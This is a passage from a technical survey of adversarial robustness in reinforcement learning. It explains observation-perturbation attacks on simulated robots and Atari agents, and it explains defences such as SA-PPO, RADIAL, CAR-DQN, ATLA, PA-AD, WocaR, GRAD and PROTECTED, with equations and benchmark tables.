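PAIRED depends on a capable antagonist. If the antagonist also uses the stride on ice, both learners earn 20 and the measured regret is 0, although the true regret is 40. The adversary is also hard to train because it makes many design decisions before it receives any reward. Some regret is unavoidable, for example when the robot has to choose between two identical doors without knowing which one is locked. Beukman and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can get stuck on such tasks and neglect others where the agent could still improve.

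Several later methods do not use a learned designer. Prioritised level replay generates tasks at random and repeats those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL, from 2022, makes small changes to such tasks and keeps the useful results. In 2024 Rutherford and colleagues found that common regret estimates correlated more closely with the agent's success rate than with its actual regret. They proposed choosing tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, which also excludes impossible tasks.

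Regret can also guide the choice of an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which keeps a separate store of high-regret environments for each of several opponents and selects the opponent and environment together. The two choices interact, since an opponent that is easy to beat on most race tracks may be very hard to beat on one with sharp bends. As training progressed, MAESTRO selected race tracks with more sharp turns and laser-tag levels with more walls.

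## Policies that change little when the observation is perturbed

An adversary that controls the sensors changes only what the agent sees, whereas the adversaries of the last two sections push on the robot or change its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues formalised this case and derived a defence from it, which penalises a policy during training if small changes in the observation cause large changes in its actions.

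### False observations of a true state

The state-adversarial Markov decision process extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, which contains the states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. The adversary picks an observation $\hat s$ from $B(s)$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state $s$. In the experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation whose entries are all within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones.

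In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state and the adversary changes what happens next, for example by making the floor icy. Here the adversary changes only the observation, so a robot's sensor might report ice on a normal floor. This model also differs from ordinary partial observability, where each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. A faulty sensor may misread one time in ten whatever the robot does, but an adversary that knows the policy can cause misreadings exactly when they do the most harm.

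As before, finding the best attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process, here with the false observations in $B(s)$ as the adversary's actions. The policy's worst-case value therefore satisfies

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V_\pi(s')\right]$$

The right-hand side is a contraction, so repeated sweeps converge to this value, as in robust value iteration. The adversary can achieve it without memory or randomness.

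Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary problem, the agent can choose its action separately for each state. Here, it must use the same action probabilities whenever it observes $\hat s$, even though the adversary can produce that observation from different true states, and an action that suits one of those states may be wrong in another.

### Two states that look alike

Suppose an environment has two states, L and R, and never moves between them. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step for choosing left in L or right in R, and nothing for the other action. The adversary can make either state look like the other to the agent. The table gives the reward per step in L and R.

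| Policy | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Go the way the observation indicates | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Always go left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Flip a coin | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

A memoryless policy here consists of two numbers, the probability $p$ of going left on seeing L and the probability $q$ of going left on seeing R. The adversary shows whichever observation makes the correct action less likely, so the agent earns $\min(p,q)$ in L and $1-\max(p,q)$ in R. These add up to $1-|p-q|$, which is at most 1. "Always left" earns 1 in L and "always right" earns 1 in R, so a policy that was optimal in both states would need a sum of 2, which no memoryless policy can reach.

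Randomness can also be necessary, because every deterministic policy earns 0 in at least one of the two states and so does worse there than the coin flip. Zhang and colleagues proved both results with a similar three-state example. They suggest that the usual definition of optimality may not suit these problems.

Judging a policy by its average return across starting states is a weaker standard that avoids the difficulty. If 60 per cent of episodes start in L, "always left" has the best average under attack. Memory can also help if the agent sees its rewards, as in the earlier example with two levers. Zhang and colleagues left policies with memory to later work.

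### From a bound on the loss to a penalty

Even without an optimal policy, the damage from an attack is limited if the policy acts similarly on similar observations. Zhang and colleagues proved that

$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\right]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities. Their constant is

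$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

The published proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term. Restoring it gives $\alpha=2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, this raises $\alpha$ only from 19,802 to 20,000.

Either constant makes the bound very loose. With these rewards, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound falls below 200 only if the total variation distance stays under 0.01 in every state. It therefore justifies keeping this distance small but is rarely a useful guarantee.

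Turning the bound into a penalty takes three steps. The total variation distance is hard to compute for most policies, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, using the inequality $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the divergence has a simple formula. Finally, they replace the maximum over all states with a sum over the states that the agent visits:

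$$\mathcal R=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

If a false reading can shift a motor's mean torque by 0.1 and the torque's standard deviation is 0.5, that motor adds 0.02 to the penalty.

A policy that ignores its observations has no penalty at all, so training has to balance the penalty against the return with a weight $\kappa$. The two-state example shows what can go wrong. Suppose both states are equally common and the objective is the natural reward per step minus $\kappa$ times the total variation distance. The objective is then

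$$\tfrac12+(p-q)\left(\tfrac12-\kappa\right)$$

The best policy follows the observation when $\kappa$ is below 0.5, so it has no protection against attacks. Once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.5, the best policy ignores the observation and earns half as much reward when there is no attack. The penalty works better when $B(s)$ contains only states that call for similar actions.

### Finding the worst observation

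The penalty contains a maximum over $B(s)$ that training has to compute for every visited state. Plain gradient ascent from the true observation fails because the quantity being maximized is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues offer two solutions.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is one way to search for the worst-case perturbation. It adds random noise to each gradient step to move the search away from its starting point. The experiments used ten steps per state for one algorithm and five for another. Like other approximate searches, it can miss the worst case.

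The other, convex relaxation, computes an upper limit on the penalty for all observations in $B(s)$ at once. Its simplest version passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes $\max(0,2x-1)$ outputs a value between 0 and 0.2, and the next layer starts from that range. The true penalty cannot exceed the upper limit, so training reduces the limit. But the ranges can grow much too wide, because the calculation treats signals that rise and fall together as independent. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a tighter relaxation, which takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

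### Adding the penalty to three algorithms

Like TRPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. SA-PPO adds $\kappa\mathcal R$ to PPO's loss. The budget $\varepsilon$ grows from zero to its final value over the first three quarters of training, so the agent can begin to learn the task before the penalty takes full effect.

DDPG's policies are deterministic, and the total variation distance between two different deterministic actions is always 1, however close the torques are. Zhang and colleagues get around this by imagining normally distributed noise added to each action. For small changes, the distance between the noisy actions is proportional to the distance between the original ones, so SA-DDPG penalises

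$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\rVert_2$$

DQN chooses from a short list of actions, and an attack matters only if it changes which one has the highest estimated value. If $a^*$ is the agent's choice in the true state, SA-DQN's penalty is

$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\left[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\right],\,-c\right\}$$

The SA-DQN penalty stops falling once the Q-value of $a^*$ is at least $c$ higher than that of every other action for all observations in $B(s)$. Training on one graphics card took about 15 hours per game for ordinary DQN, about 40 for SA-DQN with gradient search, and about 50 for SA-DQN with convex relaxation.

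### Returns on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested each PPO agent with five attacks and recorded the lowest return. One attack maximises the change in the action, which the penalty limits. Another, robust Sarsa, first trains a new value function for the frozen policy, then looks for the observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest value. The table gives the natural return followed by the return under the strongest attack.

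| Task | $\varepsilon$ | PPO | SA-PPO, noisy gradient search | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The penalty raised the return under attack on all three tasks and usually did not lower the return without an attack. On Humanoid, which is hard to train, it even raised this natural return, and repeating the training at least 15 times per method gave the same result. On Hopper, however, attacks still reduced the return by at least 60 per cent. Training PPO directly on attacked observations in half of all steps performed very poorly, with a natural return of only 174 on Hopper.

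Returns depend heavily on which attack is used. On Hopper, the SA-PPO agent trained with convex relaxation scored 3,698 under an older attack based on PPO's value function, almost the same as without an attack, but only 1,236 under the robust Sarsa attack. None of the five attacks solves the adversary's full decision problem, so an attacker trained to plan ahead may lower these returns further.

SA-DDPG raised the return under attack on all five tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried. On Ant, a four-legged robot, SA-DDPG with gradient search raised the return under attack from 142 to 2,007 and the return without an attack from 1,487 to 2,186. The method of finding the worst observation mattered more on InvertedPendulum, where ordinary DDPG scored 92 out of 1,000 under attack, SA-DDPG with gradient search scored 423, and SA-DDPG with convex relaxation scored the full 1,000.

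On Pong, SA-DQN kept the maximum score of 21 under attack. Behzadan and Munir's adversarial training had earlier raised the score under attack to −5, but it scored −21 when Zhang and colleagues repeated it with a ten-step attack. SA-DQN somewhat lowered the return without an attack in other games. On Freeway, the version with convex relaxation scored 30 with and without an attack, while ordinary DQN scored 34 without one and 0 with one.

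### Penalising only the harmful changes

The smoothness penalty treats a switch between two equally good actions like a switch that ends the game. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weight each possible switch by how much it would cost. Their method, RADIAL, trains on

$$\kappa L_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{nom}}$ is the algorithm's usual loss. For DQN, RADIAL first computes a guaranteed lower limit $\underline Q$ and upper limit $\overline Q$ on each action's estimated value over all observations in $B(s)$. If the lower limit for the action taken, $a$, is above the upper limit for every other action, no allowed attack can change the choice. Otherwise the ranges overlap, and the loss adds up the weighted overlaps:

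$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_y D_y\,\max\left(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12D_y\right)$$

Here $D_y=\max(0,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y))$ is the value lost by taking $y$ instead of $a$. The term $\tfrac12D_y$ asks for a wider safety margin against worse actions.

Suppose the agent's action is worth 10, two alternatives are worth 9.9 and 6, and an attack can shift each estimate by up to 2. The range of the 9.9 action overlaps almost completely with that of the agent's action, but it adds only $0.1\times3.95$, about 0.4, to the loss. The range of the 6 action only touches that of the agent's action, but it adds $4\times2=8$. Training therefore concentrates on preventing the worse mistake. With the same ranges, SA-DQN's penalty would depend entirely on the 9.9 action.

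This weighting doesn't carry over to continuous actions, which have no list of alternatives to compare. RADIAL's PPO version instead minimises an upper bound on PPO's loss. The bound uses the lowest probability that any allowed observation could give an action if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest if it turned out worse.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL withstood perturbations up to five times as large as earlier methods could, and needed between a half and a tenth of the computation of Zhang and colleagues' method. RADIAL needs less computation partly because it uses the simplest range calculation, which Zhang and colleagues had avoided because its loose limits can make training unstable. In a later comparison on identical hardware, RADIAL took about 12 hours and SA-DQN about 27.

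All these defences protect only against changes inside $B(s)$. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), ordinary agents were more robust than SA-DQN and RADIAL agents to changes such as image rotation or altered brightness and contrast.

### When the best natural policy is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that cases with no optimal robust policy are rare. Their consistency assumption requires every observation in $B(s)$ to have the same optimal action as $s$ when there is no attack. The two-state example breaks this assumption because the adversary can show R when the true state is L, and the two states have different optimal actions.

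If the assumption holds, the best natural policy takes the same action whichever observation the adversary shows, so its return is the same under attack. No policy can get a higher return under attack than the best natural return, so this policy is also optimal under attack in every state, and robustness doesn't require giving up any natural return.

Taken literally, the assumption is too strong for most continuous problems. If any two states closer than $\varepsilon$ share an optimal action, then so do any two states joined by a chain of steps shorter than $\varepsilon$. In a connected state space, such a chain joins every pair of states, so the same action would be optimal everywhere. But a cart balancing a pole must push left when the pole leans left and right when it leans right, so the optimal action has to change somewhere in between.

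Li and colleagues accept that exceptions exist but argue that they are few. They prove that the assumption can fail only within $\varepsilon$ of a state where two actions tie or where the optimal values jump. They estimate the volume of these states at around $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. That estimate fits isolated points, but a boundary between two actions is usually a surface. For example, if a straight line down the middle divides a unit square, the states within 0.01 of the line cover 2 per cent of the area, while the estimate gives 0.01 per cent.

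The volume of the region near decision boundaries is a poor measure of the risk, because an agent may spend most of its time there. A good cart-pole controller, for example, keeps the pole almost upright, where the best action switches. But a wrong action near a boundary does little harm if the optimal values change smoothly. The danger is greatest where they change abruptly, such as at the edge of a cliff.

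The assumption is much more plausible for Atari games with a budget of 1/255. Moving a ball by one pixel changes some pixels by far more than that, so the adversary cannot make one ball position look exactly like another. The chain of short steps therefore doesn't connect different game images, whereas it can connect different joint angles and speeds, because these vary continuously.

### Why ordinary training still misses the robust policy

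Ordinary DQN agents are easy to fool, even though agents trained to find the best natural policy should be robust if that policy is robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to DQN reducing the average error of its estimates, which can leave large errors in narrow regions. For example, a value function could be correct almost everywhere but have thin spikes of wrong values spaced less than $\varepsilon$ apart. The agent rarely lands on a spike by chance, but an adversary can reach one from any state. Limiting the largest error rules out these spikes.

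Their algorithm, CAR-DQN, approximates the largest error on a batch of recorded transitions. For transition $i$, from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ with action $a_i$ and reward $r_i$, it computes

$$e_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\left|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s_i',a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\right|$$

where $\bar Q$ is a delayed copy of the network. The loss is a weighted sum of these errors, with weights proportional to $e^{e_i/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=1$, a transition with an error of 3 gets 88 per cent of the weight when the only other error is 1. Unlike SA-DQN and RADIAL, CAR-DQN has no separate robustness term to balance against the ordinary loss.

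The table gives Li and colleagues' measurements of natural returns and the lower of two attacked returns, with $\varepsilon=1/255$. The last row comes from a separate set of runs in the same paper.

| Method | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1,317 / 0 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 1,249 / 966 | 33,380 / 20,482 |
| CAR-DQN, gradient search | 1,307 / 1,243 | 49,700 / 43,286 |
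| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| CAR-DQN, convex relaxation | 1,356 / 1,356 | 49,500 / 48,050 |

CAR-DQN's advantage over SA-DQN was large with gradient search and small with convex relaxation. RADIAL scored 1,342 on BankHeist with and without an attack, close to CAR-DQN's score. The small gaps between natural and attacked returns show that the two goals hardly conflict on these games at this budget, but not that the consistency assumption holds for larger budgets or for robots.

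CAR-DQN takes one maximum over false observations and another over transitions, and an ablation helps to separate their effects. With all transitions weighted equally, CAR-DQN still scored 36,740 under attack on RoadRunner, where DQN scored 0, so most of the protection comes from searching for the worst observation. Using only the worst transition in each batch lowered even the return without an attack, to 25,160, because the agent wasted most of its data.

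### Continuous actions and other successors

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, replace the consistency assumption with a restriction on the adversary, which may show the agent only observations that have the same optimal action as the true state. An optimal robust policy then always exists, but the original difficulty remains if a real attacker ignores the restriction. They argue that the difference is negligible in complex environments, for the same reasons as before.

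They also extend the method to PPO and report better results than earlier defences on MuJoCo tasks. However, their theory covers only a finite set of actions. With continuous actions, the optimal action can change with every change in the state. In the earlier cart problem without an adversary, the best correction is 0.618 times the distance from the mark, so no two positions share an optimal action. An adversary restricted in this way could not alter the observed position, even though a small misreading would make the correction only slightly wrong.

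Other successors change the network or the training data. According to Li and colleagues, Nie and colleagues (2024) built the agent from a network whose outputs cannot change faster than a fixed rate as its inputs change, which reduces the need to search for attacks during training. Sun and Zheng (2024) use a generative model to try to recover the true state before the agent acts. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) applies the state-adversarial model to algorithms that learn from stored experience, which can reuse each simulated step many times. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses guarantees for agents that must avoid rare, very low returns as well as achieve a good average.

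## Training against learned attackers on the observations

The smoothness penalty limits how much a false observation can change the agent's next action, but it does not account for where that action leads. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both are safe when nobody attacks, but on the risky route even a tiny change in the agent's actions can lead it to the bomb. A smooth policy gives little protection there, so the agent has to learn to take the other route.

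Step-by-step attacks on the observations are equally short-sighted, and *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls them myopic. Early adversarial training relied on such attacks. Behzadan and Munir, for example, added altered frames to DQN's stored experience. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, they chose the alterations that maximised the gap between the network's estimate and its one-step target.

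### An adversary that plans ahead

Because finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, reinforcement learning can solve it approximately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a neural network for this. It receives the true state $s$ and outputs a vector $\Delta$ with one number for each entry of the observation. The agent then sees

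$$\hat s=s+\mathrm{clip}(\Delta,-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

where clipping keeps every change within the budget. As in RARL, the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. It maximises this over the whole episode, so it can plan ahead. It only needs to run the agent, without access to the weights or gradients.

On the four-legged robot Ant, an ordinary PPO agent earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack. The robust Sarsa attack, the strongest until then, cut this to 268, and the learned adversary cut it to −872. The older attack could make an agent stop moving, while the learned adversary could make it move backwards.

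An agent can have this weakness even without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid with a target worth 1 and traps worth −1, then let an adversary misreport the agent's position as a neighbouring cell. The adversary made the agent run into a trap repeatedly, so its total undiscounted reward fell without limit.

### Alternating training and memory

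Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains the agent against this adversary in the usual alternation, with one PPO update for the agent and then one for the adversary. The agent's updates have to use the altered observations, since Zhang and colleagues got worse results with the true states.

In RARL, the agent sees the true state, so against a fixed adversary it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In ATLA, the same observation can come from several true states, so the agent's past observations and actions can help it infer the current one. Suppose a joint can move by at most 1 degree per step, but its sensor reports a jump of 3 degrees. An agent that remembers the previous reading can tell that at least one of the two readings is wrong. On the small grid, a planner for partially observable problems found a policy with eight memory states that nearly eliminated the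 adversary's effect.

Such planners can't handle simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the agent a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives its natural return and then its lowest return under six kinds of attack. SA-PPO is PPO with the smoothness penalty and has no memory.

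| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

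Memory gave little protection without adversarial training. ATLA without memory was less robust than SA-PPO on all four tasks, although the paper's text claims an advantage on Hopper and Walker2d. With memory, ATLA was more robust than SA-PPO on those two tasks, but the margins are small compared with the variation between episodes.

Adding the smoothness penalty to ATLA gave the best result under attack on every task. The combination's return under attack was 11 per cent higher than SA-PPO's on Walker2d and 50 to 65 per cent higher on the other tasks. The penalty mattered most on Ant, whose observation has 111 entries. Strengthening the penalty could not replace training against the adversary on Hopper, where no weight that Zhang and colleagues tried made SA-PPO as robust as the full ATLA agent. The largest weight reduced the return without an attack to 1,436.

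### Choosing the action instead of the pixels

ATLA's adversary has to choose a number for every entry of the observation, which means 11 numbers for Hopper but 7,056 for a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels. Most of these choices make no difference, because an altered image matters only through its effect on the agent's action probabilities. Sun and colleagues therefore split the attack into two parts, the director and the actor. The director learns by reinforcement learning how to change the agent's decision. The actor then searches, without any learning, for an altered observation that produces the change.

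Against a DQN agent, the director names a target action $\hat a$ in each state, and the actor looks for the observation that achieves

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\left[\pi(\hat a|\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a|\hat s)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the network's scores for the actions. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses among at most 18 options, however large the image is. If the agent samples its actions from a distribution, the director chooses a direction, such as "more left and less right", and the actor shifts the probabilities that way as far as the budget allows. For robots with continuous actions, the director outputs target torques, and the actor brings the agent's action as close to them as it can.

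This method, PA-AD, can in principle find the worst attack. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the strongest attacks always pushes the policy as far as possible in some direction, so the director only has to find the right directions. The proof assumes that both parts of the method solve their problems exactly, but the experiments used approximations. PA-AD also needs white-box access.

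On the game RoadRunner, with a budget of 0.0005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the adversary that chose every pixel reduced a DQN agent's return only slightly, from 46,278 to 43,615. PA-AD reduced it to 0 after the same number of training steps. PA-AD was also much stronger on Ant, where it cut the ordinary agent's return to −2,580. The older adversary did more damage on HalfCheetah, where observations have only 17 entries.

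PA-AD also exposed weaknesses in agents that had seemed robust. On Ant, the ATLA agent with memory and the penalty had kept a return of at least 3,765 under the earlier attacks, but its return fell to 220 under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues then used PA-AD as the adversary in alternating training, a method they call PA-ATLA. The resulting agent kept a return of 2,986 under PA-AD.

### Estimating the worst case without an adversary

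ATLA and PA-ATLA spend much of their simulated experience on training the adversary. Liang and colleagues avoid this with WocaR, which estimates the worst-case value from the agent's own transitions. For a policy $\pi$, let $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ be the set of actions that an allowed false observation could make it take in state $s'$. The worst-case value then satisfies

$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\right]$$

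Suppose the agent earns 1 now and would normally take an action worth 10 in the next state. An attack could make it take an action worth 4, but not one worth 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the ordinary target is 10 and the worst-case target is 4.6. An agent that trains on the worst-case target has a reason to avoid places where a single wrong action would greatly reduce its return, such as the route past the bomb.

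The exact set of reachable actions is hard to compute, so WocaR uses convex relaxation to find a larger set that contains it. If this set wrongly included the action worth 0, the target in the example would fall to 1. In theory, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case value, and an estimate that is too low can make the agent overcautious. In practice, another neural network learns the worst-case values, and its errors can push the estimate above the true value. During training, the estimates followed the same trend as the return under PA-AD, but Liang and colleagues could not compare the two amounts directly because training rescales the rewards.

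WocaR trains the policy on a combination of the ordinary and worst-case values and adds a smoothness penalty. It gives this penalty more weight in states where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value. In Pong, for example, the weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle.

The table shows the lowest return under five kinds of attack and the training time in hours on the same type of graphics card. ATLA here includes memory and the penalty, and WocaR's agents also have memory.

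| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hours, Hopper | Hours, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| ATLA | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,529 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| WocaR | 2,390 | 2,722 | 4,269 | 3,164 | 2.3 | 8.7 |

WocaR was the most robust method on all four tasks, though its lead over PA-ATLA on Ant was small. Its natural returns were within 5 per cent of PA-ATLA's. WocaR took 59 per cent less time than ATLA on Hopper and 32 per cent less on Ant. It needed 2 million simulated steps on Hopper and 7.5 million on Ant, compared with 5 million and 10 million for ATLA.

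On Walker2d, the WocaR agent walked with its body lowered, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues regard as a possible sign that it had overfit to its adversary.

On Atari games, a version of WocaR for DQN took about 18 hours to train, roughly half as long as SA-DQN. It gave only limited protection against larger perturbations. On RoadRunner, PA-AD with a budget of 3/255 cut WocaR's return from 44,156 to 8,239. Under the same attack, SA-DQN's return was 5,516 and RADIAL's was 1,290.

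### Perturbations that change slowly

All these adversaries can reverse a sensor error from one step to the next. Real disturbances often persist. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the adversary must satisfy

$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\varepsilon$$

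In most experiments $\bar\varepsilon$ was a fifth of $\varepsilon$. An adversary that can shift a reading by up to 0.05 then needs ten steps to change the error from +0.05 to −0.05.

Any attack that meets both limits also meets the first, so adding the second limit cannot make the true worst case worse. Yet WocaR agents earned lower returns against adversaries trained with a tighter second limit. The less restricted adversaries had therefore missed some of the most harmful attacks. Liang and colleagues suggest that the second limit makes the search easier because it leaves fewer choices at each step. It also favours steady errors in one direction, which can unbalance a robot more than alternating errors.

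Their defence, GRAD, keeps growing collections of agents and adversaries:

1. Measure the return of every agent against every adversary.
2. Treat the results as a payoff table and compute an equilibrium, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn with these probabilities, and a new adversary against agents drawn in the same way.
4. Add both to the collections and repeat.

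Keeping the older adversaries prevents the agent from forgetting how to resist them. Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and the actions are discrete. The proof doesn't cover robots with continuous torques.

In tests on five simulated robots, GRAD's average return under slowly changing observation attacks was 45 per cent higher than that of the strongest comparison method. One of the comparison methods was a version of PA-ATLA trained against the same kind of attack, so familiarity with slow perturbations alone is unlikely to explain the gain. GRAD also worked when the adversary altered actions. On Humanoid, its return was 40 per cent higher than the other methods' under slowly changing action attacks and 17 per cent higher under unrestricted ones. Its main drawback is the amount of training, since it may need several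 rounds, each with a new agent and a new adversary.

### Choosing among policies during deployment

A single policy trained for the worst case may earn less return when attacks are weak or absent, just as the walking robot's shuffle earned less on carpet than its long stride. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, train several policies and let the agent choose among them after deployment. Their method, PROTECTED, would let the walking robot keep both gaits.

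It builds the set one policy at a time. Given the existing policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, it searches for a new policy $\pi$ and an adversary $\nu$ that achieve

$$\max_{\pi,\nu}\left[J(\pi,\nu)-\max_{i\le k}J(\pi_i,\nu)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. This adversary does not minimise the agent's return. It looks for conditions under which the new policy does better than every existing one. If the set contained only the shuffle, for example, the stride would qualify because it earns 30 more on carpet.

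After deployment, the agent picks one policy at random at the start of each episode and adjusts the probabilities according to the returns:

$$\omega_{t+1}(\pi)\propto\exp\left(\eta\sum_{i\le t}\hat R_i(\pi)\right)$$

Here $\omega_{t+1}(\pi)$ is the probability of picking $\pi$ for the next episode, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the agent adapts. $\hat R_i(\pi)$ is the return in episode $i$ divided by the probability of picking $\pi$, or zero if the agent used another policy. The division compensates for the agent trying some policies less often than others.

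This rule has a guarantee even if the adversary changes its attack from one episode to the next. With $K$ policies, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected average return falls short of that of the best single policy in the set by at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 20 per cent of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 320,000 episodes. Adaptation was much faster in the experiments, where the agent identified the best policy for an unchanging attack within 800 episodes. That is still a lot of episodes for a physical robot that might fall in many of them.

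The set may also have to be very large. Liu and colleagues constructed a problem with two states and two actions where any set with fewer than $2^H$ policies leaves a substantial gap to the best possible response, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is more than a million policies. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can always adapt well enough to match the best of all possible policies. This proof relies on an adversary that can make very different states look alike, and they note that it may not apply when the budget is small and similar states behave similarly.

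On MuJoCo tasks, three policies were enough to improve on earlier methods. With five, PROTECTED's lowest return under four kinds of attack was 5,803 on Walker2d and 4,312 on Ant, compared with WocaR's 2,722 and 3,164. Its lead on Hopper and HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between episodes. Without an attack, its return on Walker2d was 6,319, compared with 4,472 for ordinary PPO, so part of the gain there may come from better walking rather than better resistance to attacks. Training took about twice as long as it did for PA-ATLA or WocaR.

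Liu and colleagues also tested the agent on Ant against adversaries that switched PA-AD on and off, either at regular intervals or at random. PROTECTED had a higher average return than the single-policy methods in both cases.

### Reconstructing the true state

A defence can also try to remove the perturbation before the agent acts. Altered game images are often ones the game could never produce. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses this fact to recover a set of likely true states with a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noisy data into realistic examples.

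The diffusion model first learns what unaltered states look like by training on episodes without attacks. When an altered image arrives, the defence adds a little random noise to it and runs several denoising steps. It repeats this to produce a set of candidate states, and the agent uses pessimistic Q-learning to choose an action based on these candidates. The defence uses the diffusion model during both training and deployment. Generating the candidates takes a lot of computation, so the method is less suitable for real-time decisions.

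Using a diffusion model to remove alterations from images works best when the altered images are unrealistic. If an adversary can turn one valid game image into another, the diffusion model has no obvious error to remove. Attackers can also use diffusion models to guide their perturbations, as *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

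## Tests, certificates and benchmarks for single-agent defences

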